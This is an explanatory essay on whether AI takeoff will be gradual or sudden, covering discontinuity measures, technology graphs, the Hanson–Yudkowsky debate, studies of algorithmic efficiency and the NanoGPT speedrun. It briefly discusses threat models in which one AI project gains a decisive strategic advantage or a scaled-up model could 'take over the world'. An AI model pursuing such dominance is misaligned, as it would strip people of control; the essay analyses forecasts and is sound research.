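# Whether AI progress is gradual or sudden: arguments from the structure of technological development

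## What is the disagreement, and what is meant by the structure of technology?

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it, will look like. Some expect AI to keep improving along recognisable trends, perhaps very quickly, with many companies and countries holding comparable systems throughout. Others expect AI to matter fairly little until one project finds something that the rest lack and pulls far ahead of the others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research institute RAND, lists takeoff as one of three questions that divide forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The other two are whether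 present methods can reach AGI at all and how quickly the economy would adopt it.

Much of the dispute about takeoff comes from a dispute about the structure of technology, meaning how many advances separate present AI from AI far beyond the human level, how large they are, which depend on others, and how many alternative routes there are. Someone who thinks many small advances remain will tend to expect a more gradual takeoff than someone who thinks a single crucial advance is missing.

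### Three questions that people run together

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) described the dispute as being between "fast takeoff", meaning a breakthrough within a small group, and a continuous acceleration spread more widely. This description combines three questions: whether progress departs from its previous trend, how fast it is, and whether one team ends up with most of it.

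A *discontinuity* is an advance that puts some measure of progress far above its earlier trend. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the history and future of AI, measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the old rate would have brought the same gain. For instance, ratings on a long-running list of chess programs jumped in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of progress. By this method, the size of a discontinuity depends on how fast the measure was already improving. If a measure has doubled every two years and a new method improves it eightfold at once, the gain is three doublings, or a discontinuity of six years. If the measure has doubled every month, the same gain is worth only three months, and hardly anyone would call it a discontinuity.

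Whether progress looks gradual or sudden also depends a good deal on the measure. Martin and Eth (2021), in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, imagine a language model whose accuracy on a test rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent, exactly on trend, after its developers give it ten times the computing power. If the better model can plan a year ahead while the weaker one could plan only a day ahead, its economic value has jumped. Progress is then discontinuous in economic value but not in accuracy.

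Takeoff speed refers to how long takeoff lasts. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Christiano proposed another test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growing about 19 per cent a year, several times the fastest rate the world economy has sustained. So a takeoff that is slow by Christiano's test could last only a few years, which would make it moderate on Bostrom's scale.

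The term "slow takeoff" has confused people. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024), the LessWrong writer Raemon complains that newcomers take "slow" to mean that powerful AI is far off. Gradual progress may well bring it sooner, Raemon argues, because developers would use AI for AI research early on and not just at the end. Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp".

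Smooth progress can be very fast. In 2023, Tom Davidson modelled AI takeoff and predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but the slope is still dangerously steep.

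The same thing is easy to see in an equation. Let A stand for the capability of AI, and suppose that better AI speeds up AI research, so that the rate of improvement depends on A itself:

dA/dt = k·Aʳ

With r = 1 this gives ordinary exponential growth. With any r above 1, as Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains, A becomes infinite at a finite date. If r = 2 and AI at first improves by 10 per cent a year, the first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half years and the third fifteen months, and A becomes infinite at year ten. Something would stop the real process before that date, and other smooth curves outgrow every exponential without ever becoming infinite. The r = 2 curve contains no jump, but someone who had extended the early 10 per cent a year would still report a break in the trend, so the choice of trend matters as much as the choice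 of measure.

The remaining question is who holds the result. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. AI Impacts thinks such a lead arguably requires a large discontinuity. But very fast, smooth progress might also produce one because, as Forethought notes, it widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. If a rival trails by six months, the leader is 19 per cent more capable when capability doubles every two years, and 64 times as capable when it doubles every month. Fast progress doesn't guarantee concentration, however, since Martin and Eth point out that progress could accelerate evenly for everybody. They also allow that progress could be continuous and still involve only a few projects, because the fixed costs keep everyone else out.

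### Who expected what in 2021

Two people who both expect a jump in AI progress may have different jumps in mind. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, distinguished *sudden emergence* from an *explosive aftermath*. In a sudden emergence, a series of mostly inconsequential systems ends in a leap to extremely capable ones. In an explosive aftermath, AI improves extremely rapidly to superintelligence once the first highly capable system exists, however gradually that system came about. Issawiki's entries *Sudden emergence* and *Explosive aftermath* call these a discontinuity *to* AGI and a discontinuity *from* AGI, and add that "hard takeoff" could often mean either.

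One can expect AI to emerge suddenly without assuming that it improves itself. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes expects some future kind of AI to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. Conversely, explosive progress after AI emerges need not include a discontinuity in the strict sense. If each improvement makes the next only slightly quicker, no single step breaks the trend, although the overall progress may look like a jump from outside.

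For people living through it, sudden AI progress differs from gradual progress mostly in what comes beforehand. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* contrasts a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough sets off the explosion, with a "turbocharged economy", in which AI first drives growth in many sectors and people learn to handle it by trial and error.

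In 2021, Martin and Eth made a table of positions that people had taken publicly. It covers Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Christiano; the economist Robin Hanson, who had debated these questions with Yudkowsky since 2008; and an unnamed sceptic. They define an *intelligence explosion* as AI speeding up AI progress until the progress curve is close to vertical over a large range. They ask separately about a jump around the human level that is not caused by self-improvement.

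| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Jump around human level, apart from self-improvement? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth once the technology has matured | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Doubles every few weeks to months | Doubles every few years, or more slowly |
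| Many comparably powerful systems? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected an intelligence explosion but disagreed about whether a sudden jump in capability would come first. Christiano doubted it would, because somebody can usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before anybody builds the full version. Hanson rejected both the explosion and the jump, but still expected the economy to double in weeks or months, rather than the couple of decades it takes today. So "fast against slow" describes their disagreement poorly.

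The table shows positions as of 2021. Some of these people have since changed their views, and forecasts of AGI have moved from mid-century towards the near term, as Sarma and colleagues report. The table's yes and no answers also omit a lot of the doubt people had in 2021. For example, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022).

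### A small technology graph

A *technology graph* is a diagram of possible advances, with arrows showing which must come before others. Many people call it a tech tree, after the diagrams in historical strategy games. *Technology Trees* discusses how the designers of these games force a set sequence on the player. beSpacific's *Historical tech tree* describes a tree of real inventions from prehistory onwards, drawn by Étienne Fortier-Dubois. It is meant for exploring the past, and Fortier-Dubois makes only modest claims about its use for prediction.

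Here is a much smaller, invented one. Engineers want a delivery van that drives with nobody aboard, and they will have it once they have F, H, I and J.

| | Advance | Has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| A | Affordable laser scanner | nothing |
| B | Recognising objects in camera images | nothing |
| C | Judging distances from camera images | B |
| D | Live three-dimensional picture of the street | A or C |
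| E | Predicting what other road users will do | D |
| F | Planning a path through traffic | E |
| G | Electronic steering and brakes | nothing |
| H | Backup brakes | G |
| I | Detailed street maps | nothing |
| J | Radio link to a remote helper | nothing |

*Depth* is the number of advances on the longest chain in which each must wait for the one before. For engineers who use the laser scanner, that chain is A, D, E, F, so the depth is four. Suppose every advance takes one group of engineers one year. The laser route takes eight advances, so one group needs eight years. Two groups need four years if one works through A, D, E and F while the other does G, H, I and J. Adding further groups saves no more time. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives a more realistic example, doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers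 could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds.

*Width* is the number of advances that people can work on at the same time. On the first day it is five: A, B, G, I and J. The van requires G, I and J, whereas A and B begin *alternative routes*, which are different sets of advances that reach the same capability. A project with many necessary tasks takes as long as the slowest one, but a project with many alternative routes takes only as long as the quickest. Suppose four lines of work each have an independent 50 per cent chance of success within the year. The engineers' chance of finishing that year is 1 in 16 if they need all four, and 15 in 16 if any one will do.

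The two sorts of width also affect rivals differently. When many tasks are necessary, a rich team can put a group on each of them at once, while a poor team has to take them in turn and falls behind. A firm that alone controls one of the tasks, for example through a patent on the backup brakes, can hold up everyone else. A firm has much less of this power when there are substitute routes. If one firm has a monopoly on the laser scanner, a rival with two groups can take the camera route through B, C, D, E and F, which is one step longer. The rival then has its van in five years instead of four, so the monopoly gives the firm a one-year lead.

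It is quite possible that AI has many such routes. Martin and Eth write that even one type of human-level AI may not require one particular set of breakthroughs, and that researchers can probably substitute more computing power for new ideas, or the reverse.

The arrows in the graph don't show how large the advances are. *Lumpiness* is the degree to which total progress is concentrated in a few large advances. We can measure the van's progress by the share of driving it handles while a person watches from the driver's seat. The eight advances on the laser route might each add 12.5 percentage points, or E might add 65 points and the other seven 5 each. Depth and width are the same in both cases, but in the lumpier one, whoever reaches E first gains most of the available progress.

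A *missing piece* is a last component without which the others yield little, so that adding it causes a jump. Suppose the engineers have everything except J, the radio link. Somebody still has to sit in every van in case it gets stuck, so no deliveries are made with nobody aboard. Once the engineers fit the radio, the whole fleet can go out with nobody aboard. The radio is unremarkable equipment, and the jump is large because J came last. If the maps had come last, they would have been the missing piece. AI Impacts would not count this jump, because it sets aside measures that start from zero. It would ask whether some broader measure, such as the cost of delivering a parcel, had jumped as well.

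Martin and Eth call the same thing "missing gears". Their likely example is whole brain emulation, a working copy of a brain in a computer, where 99 per cent of the work would presumably produce far less than 99 per cent of the abilities. They distinguish this from the case in which only a few breakthroughs remain, where each step is large because so few must cover all the remaining progress. A missing gear, by contrast, can be as small as the radio.

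## Does AI progress come from a few large insights or many small ones?

In 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the lumpiness of AI progress on the blog they shared. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into how thinking works might take a single project most of the way to superhuman AI. One of his reasons was that human brains have much the same design as chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have built cities and landed on the Moon. Apparently, then, a small change in design can make a huge difference to what a mind can do. Hanson thought ability comes mainly from a vast stock of tools and knowledge, which many people build up piece by piece and which one project could not quickly replace.

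Hanson restated this case in 2018, writing that research on innovation usually finds most of the value in many small innovations, and that computer science has looked no different so far. He allowed for exceptions such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he gave the example of locomotives, for which performance figures go back to about 1800. The performance of the best locomotive available rises unevenly, but the largest jumps make up only a small part of the total rise. Big ideas also tend to need many small ones before they work, so their benefits arrive gradually.

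Hanson doesn't accept the evolutionary argument either. He reads the literature on human uniqueness as attributing language and culture to several modest improvements in the brain rather than a new architecture. AI Impacts objects instead that evolution never selected for science or engineering. If it had, it might have produced chimp-sized brains that were only somewhat worse than ours at these things, and the jump to human ability would look less sudden.

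Lumpier progress also gives people less warning. Suppose human-level AI will take 200 years on average. If it depends on one discovery that could come at any time, there is a 1 in 200 chance of it arriving next year, which Hanson agrees is high enough to justify preparing now. If it instead takes 100 discoveries in a row, each equally unpredictable and taking two years on average, the average total is still 200 years, but the standard deviation falls from 200 years to 20, and the chance of it arriving next year is practically zero. In 2019 Hanson expected AI to take at least a century, which now looks far too long, but the calculation works the same way for 10 years as for 200.

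### How much of the total can one advance supply?

If progress takes N equal advances, each one, including the last, adds 1/N of the total, which is 10 per cent with ten advances and 0.1 per cent with a thousand. One advance can matter much more than this only if the advances are very unequal in size.

A standard model of very unequal sizes is the Pareto distribution. The chance that an advance is larger than x is

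P(X > x) = (m/x)^α, for x ≥ m

where m is the smallest possible size and α, the index, sets how quickly large advances become rare. With α = 2, an advance twice as large is four times as rare. With α = 1/2, it is only 1.4 times as rare.

The largest of N advances will typically be about m·N^(1/α), the size that only one in N advances exceeds. If α is above 1, the average size of an advance is finite, so the total grows in proportion to N. The largest advance grows more slowly, so its share of the total shrinks towards zero, roughly as N^(1/α − 1). If α is below 1, the average is infinite, and the total grows as N^(1/α). The largest advance grows at the same rate, so it keeps a substantial share however many advances there are. With α = 2, the largest of 100 advances accounts for about 8 per cent of the total on average, and the largest of 10,000 for less than 1 per cent. With α = 1/2, the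 largest accounts for about 63 per cent in both cases.

Nearly all advances could be small even if a single large one supplied most of the progress. A long list of minor improvements therefore doesn't settle the debate. Hanson's argument depends on his stronger claim that the small innovations together hold most of the value.

Yudkowsky needs something extra too. A very large advance only produces a jump near the end if it comes near the end. If the order is random, the largest of 100 advances has a 1 in 100 chance of coming last, and it may already be behind us. (How many breakthroughs remain is a separate question.)

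### AlphaGo Zero and the citation test

In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go only by playing against itself, and became stronger than earlier versions that had studied human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side. In the passage that Hanson quotes, Yudkowsky stresses that the program discarded everything people had worked out about Go and then improved very quickly, without redesigning itself. He concluded that the episode "looks nothing like the Hansonian hypothesis".

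Hanson replied that one big lump shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how lumps are distributed, just as one big earthquake shouldn't much change estimates for earthquakes, although two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence. In 2019 he conceded that AlphaGo was a lump, but said that computing had produced comparable lumps over the previous 70 years. AI Impacts made a similar point about AlphaZero, a successor that learned several games, and questioned whether anyone had been trying hard to build one system that played many games better. If few people had, a jump in that ability would be less surprising.

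The earthquake reply depends on how good the record of past events is. Seismologists have records of many thousands of earthquakes, so one more changes their estimates little. There are far fewer major AI advances, and people disagree about how to measure their size. But Go is also a favorable example for Yudkowsky, because its rules are fixed and a computer can play millions of games against itself. A program can therefore do without human knowledge more easily in Go than in, say, medicine or business.

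Yudkowsky complained that nothing short of the world ending seemed to count as evidence against Hanson's theory. Hanson responded by proposing a test based on citations. Important papers attract more citations, so if machine learning is unusually lumpy, its citations should be concentrated in unusually few papers. He cited a review in *Science* which reported that most fields share the same distribution, roughly a lognormal, once you divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. Hanson didn't run the test on machine learning, but he expected it to look like other fields. A lognormal has a finite average, so the largest item's share of the total shrinks as the number of items grows, as with a Pareto index above 1.

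I think the weakest point of this test is that nearly every field has the same curve, which could mean either that all fields are equally lumpy or that citation counts don't reflect the differences. Hanson noticed this problem himself a few days later. Citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field, in which case the best paper gets the same share whether it is slightly better than the next one or a thousand times better. He found this unlikely, but suggested that data on the value of patents might be more directly relevant. The same review also reported that papers with many citations attract more. And AI companies keep many of their improvements secret, so nobody can cite them.

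### Is intelligence one simple algorithm?

A more direct argument for a large lump is that intelligence itself may be simple. As AI Impacts sets out the argument, people can find a simple technology in a few steps, perhaps only one, so if the technology is also very valuable, each step must be a huge advance. AI Impacts also gives some reasons to think intelligence is simple: it evolved fairly quickly, and the mental moves that suffice for Go might suffice for much other thinking.

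Neuroscience offers some support for the view that progress comes from a few large insights. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes the "one learning algorithm" hypothesis, that the brain uses the same learning method for sight, language and planning. The hypothesis goes back to Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, has a simple and uniform architecture. The rival view is that the brain is a messy collection of mechanisms that evolved for particular jobs.

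AI Impacts replies that people have invented plenty of simple things before, and large jumps have still been rare. To expect one here, we would need reasons to think both that intelligence is unusually simple and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. Deep learning may also already be the simple algorithm. If so, further progress would come mostly from adding hardware, which people usually expect to bring gradual progress.

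In 2025, Steven Byrnes argued that the important insight is still to come. He wrote that large language models will never reach superintelligence. The human cortex, in his view, runs a learning algorithm that clearly can support science and engineering, though nobody knows how it works. He argued that this algorithm must be fairly simple because its design has to fit in the genome. He expects that once researchers understand it, a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system.

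An idea can be simple in hindsight and still take decades to find, so the money at stake doesn't guarantee that somebody would have found it already. Byrnes compared the problem to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that nobody had then proved despite a million-dollar prize.

The argument that a simple algorithm would lead to a sudden jump depends on Byrnes's claim that most of the work comes before the new method looks useful. LLMs easily pick up a great deal of human ability by imitating human text. A brain-like system would have to build up its understanding by itself, and by the time it could do anything that LLMs can't, it would have almost everything it needed to go much further. Byrnes also challenged those who expect gradual progress to say what would hold such a system back at that point.

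The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt answered by pointing to the efficiency of the algorithm. The first version would probably need roughly a thousand times as much computation as a brain, and researchers would run it in large data centres, and maybe combine it with LLMs, long before it could run on a gaming graphics card. Greenblatt also doubted that a simple core implies a short development, because the core of modern LLMs took many years of research even though it can be explained in about 30 pages. Another reader pointed out that evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, so partial versions of the brain's algorithm must have been useful too. The same reader admitted that one of those changes might still have supplied most of the benefit, which is the kind of concentration the Pareto index measures.

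Byrnes's argument shows that a large undiscovered insight is possible, since brains work. It gives much less reason to think that early versions of the method would be useless, and the case for a sudden jump depends on that too.

### Where the efficiency of language models came from

Researchers can measure how much different advances contributed to progress in language models. The usual measure is *algorithmic efficiency*, or how little computation a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Ho and colleagues (2024) compared hundreds of language models and estimated that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, doubling about every eight months. This trend suggests that discoveries came steadily.

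In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify these discoveries. They began with *ablations*, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it matters. They took a small Transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same error.

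Most of the gains were small. The largest, 1.87-fold, came from changing where the network rescales its internal signals. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network during training, gave a 1.67-fold gain, and a better way of representing word order gave 1.44-fold. A newer activation function, a small formula inside each layer, gave 1.17-fold, and changes to the schedule of training steps gave less than 5 per cent.

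These gains also add up to less than their separate measurements suggest. Multiplying them together with the gain from moving to Transformers gives 21.7-fold, but the real combined gain in these small models was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in the Model T because nothing around it fits, so you would overestimate how much engines have improved. Combining separate measurements of many small improvements is therefore likely to overstate their total effect.

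Even with generous published estimates for things they didn't test, such as better training data, the total stayed below 100-fold. That left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues then looked at whether the gains depend on scale. They trained Transformers of different sizes, and also LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the leading design for language before Transformers, which read text in sequence and carry a memory forward. In both, the error above an unavoidable minimum fell as a power of the computation C:

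LSTM: error ∝ C^(−0.067)

Transformer: error ∝ C^(−0.093)

This small difference in exponents gives the Transformer an advantage that grows with scale. To match the error of an LSTM trained with computation C, a Transformer needs computation proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. Its saving therefore grows as C^0.28, and each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computation multiplies the saving by about 1.9. A Transformer with four of its main post-2017 improvements removed had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093, so those improvements reduce the computation needed by about the same factor at any scale.

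Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for 2023 training budgets, and got a total gain of 3,360-fold:

| Source of the gain | Size | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Moving from LSTMs to Transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Dividing computation better between model size and training data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

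The shares are calculated using logarithms because efficiency gains multiply. The second row is the 2022 move from "Kaplan" to "Chinchilla" scaling, when developers learned that they had been making models too large and training them on too little text. The largest share, 72 per cent, is close to the average of 63 per cent expected with a Pareto index of 1/2, although one history can't establish the index.

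### Why one insight can look like a steady trend

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses an imaginary case to explain why Ho and colleagues found a smooth trend if one change supplied most of the gain. In this case, developers switch to Transformers in 2018 and never improve their algorithms again, but keep training larger models. The Transformer's advantage over LSTMs is ten times as great at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018. A method that attributes all gains beyond those from raw computation to better algorithms would then measure a further tenfold improvement after 2018, even though the algorithms had not changed.

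Computing budgets for notable models grew steadily, at about 4.1-fold a year, so the benefit of the Transformer, introduced in 2017, came gradually as developers could afford more computing. This partly supports each side of the old debate. Most of the measured gain came from one insight, as Yudkowsky would have expected, but it didn't arrive as a jump that left everybody else behind. A very important insight can also look modest at first. In Gundlach and colleagues' smallest comparisons, the Transformer was only several times as efficient as the LSTM.

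There may be other insights like this. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* looks at the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. The model's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. The innovations that helped DeepSeek most were again ones that work best at large scale.

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same algorithm, including mixture of experts, which activates only part of the network at a time. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63 per cent a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold. Both figures are correct, but only the comparison with ordinary Transformers shows a developer who already uses them whether anything has improved.

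Other methods give very different rates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computation needed to match an existing capability falls between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. A commenter on the post objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of computation, so that later models look like great advances by comparison. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the importance of scale as weak evidence that we can't infer future algorithmic progress from past progress, which seems about right to me.

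### How far to trust the extrapolation

The 3,360-fold figure is very uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues' largest models had about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so they had to extrapolate their curves across a roughly hundred-thousandfold increase in computation to reach 2023. If the true gap between the exponents is 25 per cent smaller or larger than they measured, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even if the curves still match the measured error at 10¹⁶ operations. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain throughout this range, so the finding that the gain is concentrated is more robust than the estimate of its size.

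The LSTM curve is probably the weakest part of the analysis. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The 22,000-fold estimate is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill (2025) that it may be about ten times too high.

The study also stops in 2023 and covers only how efficiently models learn to predict text. MIT CSAIL reports that the earlier estimate also didn't measure progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics. The study therefore leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training computation, far more than the gain from any component in the ablations, although reasoning models use much more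 computation per answer.

Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion to Gundlach and colleagues, partly from their results. Apart from the Transformer and its correct scaling, he thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised efficiency perhaps tenfold since 2018. He counts reasoning and training on human feedback separately, because he thinks one can't really express their benefits as efficiency gains. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* disagrees, because a much smaller model with this extra training can match a larger one without it. If the commenter is right, there has been at least one more large advance since 2018.

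Several kinds of progress have combined to lower the cost of matching GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), puts the original cost at about $43,000 and can now outperform the model for about $73, a 600-fold reduction in seven years. Byrnes roughly attributes sixfold to cheaper hardware, fivefold to better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold to tuning the software to the machine and eightfold to better data, so no single source dominates. But GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the comparison starts just after the largest advance.

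Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that leading AI companies often find improvements of around 1.2-fold, sometimes of around twofold and occasionally of around tenfold. About 13 of the smallest equal one tenfold improvement, so the smallest contribute more than the tenfold ones only if they are more than about 13 times as common. Amodei guessed that improvements of all sizes together came to about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that this figure counts some gains twice, for example by crediting algorithms with work that only keeps ever larger groups of chips running as efficiently as before.

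### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best public record of many small changes adding up is the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a language model to a fixed level of error as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model has 124 million parameters, the same as the smallest GPT-2. Training took 45 minutes at the start in May 2024. By June 2026, the fastest run took 77.34 seconds, about 35 times as fast (Wang, 2026).

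METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified the 77 records that 36 contributors had set by March 2026, when the speed-up had reached 31-fold. Shallow and moderate ideas accounted for about 21-fold of it. One such record came from upgrading a standard software library and another from lowering a single setting from 30 to 15. METR counts one idea, an optimiser called Muon, as a breakthrough, and developers of much larger models later adopted it.

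No single record accounts for most of the progress in the contest to train NanoGPT as fast as possible. Among the 21 early records copied in Ecosyste.ms' *NanoGPT (124M) in 3 minutes*, the largest step cut the training time from 22.3 to 15.2 minutes. That step combined four separate changes and made up about 11 per cent of the total improvement up to June 2026, measured on a logarithmic scale. The first record to use the Muon optimizer contributed about 7 per cent.

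Later gains have generally been smaller and harder to find. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record time stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 before falling by another fifth. In May 2026, djdumpling described in *modded nanoGPT WR* how dozens of experiments failed before the author and two classmates took 0.6 seconds off the record. The same month, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* reported that AI agents had made about 10,000 runs on a related contest and cut the number of training steps from 2,990 to 2,930. Although this 2 per cent gain is not a new paradigm, it is some evidence against Byrnes's 2025 expectation that LLMs would remain research tools and not become autonomous researchers.

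The speedrun supports Hanson's view, but its design also favours that view. Every entry starts from a Transformer, and the model's size stays nearly the same, so the contest can't reveal ideas that help only at large scale. Many of the small steps also applied large ideas developed elsewhere. METR attributes a 6.7-fold gain to ideas that contributors took directly from papers or software libraries, a threefold gain to adapted ideas and only a 1.6-fold gain to ideas invented in the contest. Failed attempts don't appear in the record.

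Some of the gains may not survive in larger models. When the organisers scaled up their October 2024 version to 1.5 billion parameters, most of the benefit carried over. The standard method cost 2.5 times as much as the scaled-up version, whereas the small version was already more than three times as fast as the standard method.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) compares the speedrun with the earlier experiments. Because the first records mostly caught up with research published since GPT-2, Gundlach spreads the gain over seven years and gets about 1.6-fold a year. The experiments give nearly the same rate for models of about this scale, but the agreement is partly luck. For 2019 to 2023, the years both cover, the speedrun implies a 6.8-fold gain and the experiments only 2.9-fold. Gundlach suspects some of the difference comes from tricks that work only in this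 contest, and that the experiments probably also missed some real innovations.

If small changes produced a further 2.4-fold gain that was missed, the Transformer's share of the total would fall from 72 to about 65 per cent. If small changes explain the entire gap between 3,360-fold and 22,000-fold, its share would fall to 59 per cent.

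## When do small steps add up to a sudden jump?

How much an advance changes a system depends on both the size of the advance and how the system's components combine. A system might have ten components, each with a quality between 0 (useless) and 1 (perfect). If each component helps regardless of the others, the system's quality is the average of the ten qualities. If all ten have to work, and each quality is the independent chance that a component does, the system's quality is their product. If the worst component limits the whole system, the system's quality is their minimum.

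| Quality of the ten components | Sum divided by ten | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| All at 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.7 |
| All at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| Nine at 0.9, one at 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| Nine at 0.9, one at 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

When all ten components improve from 0.5 to 0.9, their sum and minimum less than double, but their product rises about 350-fold. If engineers raise every component from 0.5 to 1 in five equal yearly steps, about 65 per cent of the rise in the product comes in the fifth year, although the components improve no more that year than in any other.

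A steep rise like this need not break a trend. In proportional terms, the product grew fastest in the first year, about sixfold, and slowest in the last, about threefold. If each component instead improves by 5 per cent a year, the product grows by a steady 63 per cent a year until the components approach their limits. Someone who had tracked the product from the start would have expected the rise, but it would look like a sudden jump to someone who started paying attention only once the system was useful.

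When a system performs only as well as its worst component, progress tends to stall and then jump. If nine components are at 0.9 and one is at 0.1, improving the nine doesn't improve the system, but fixing the tenth can make it up to nine times better. The second-worst component limits the size of the jump.

In 2025, Google DeepMind argued that progress is smoother when subproblems can substitute for one another. In the extreme case, the whole is the sum of its components, and one stuck at 0.1 lowers it by only 0.08, so fixing that component can't cause much of a jump. Real substitution is usually partial. A person with a poor memory can write things down, which is nearly as good as remembering for a shopping trip but much worse for a conversation.

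### The missing piece

A missing piece is a necessary component whose quality is still zero. Whole brain emulation, the usual example, needs at least a very detailed scan of a brain, a model of how its cells affect one another, and a computer fast enough to run the model. Researchers who had the scan and the computer but not the model still couldn't emulate the brain.

For the last component to cause a jump, though, it also has to work well from the start. If the first model of brain cells were crude, the first emulations might be badly confused, and they would improve as the model did. It also matters which component comes last, and *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* separates cases where it is hardware from cases where it is software. If hardware came last, the first emulation might run slowly on one of the world's largest computers, and the technology would then spread over years as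 chips got cheaper. If software came last, plenty of fast computers might already be available when somebody solved the problem.

Researchers would probably emulate small animals before people. An emulated mouse would be close to an emulated human in engineering terms, but it couldn't do office work. People who followed the research would therefore get years of warning that those who tracked only its revenues might miss almost entirely.

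This example may not carry over well to other kinds of AI. An emulation copies a finished design whose parts evolved together and depend on one another, so half of one may be of little use. AI developers can choose designs that are useful at every stage, and they have commercial reasons to do so. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* also suggests that statistical methods, which include today's language models, are more likely than other kinds of AI to improve steadily as developers scale them up.

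### The short distance from chimpanzees to humans

Yudkowsky argues that a small change in brain design made a huge difference to what humans could do, which is an evolutionary argument for a missing piece. Astral Codex Ten gives a version with numbers, in which the steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons. The first step had little effect, while the second led to mathematics and spaceships. By analogy, developers might scale up their models many times with modest results, then scale up once more and get a model that can take over the world.

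The second step took about seven million years, out of roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. If AI research, which began in the 1950s, spent the same share of its time on each stage, it would go from chimpanzee level to human level in about a year. Astral Codex Ten calls this comparison forced, and it is hard to see why the proportions should match.

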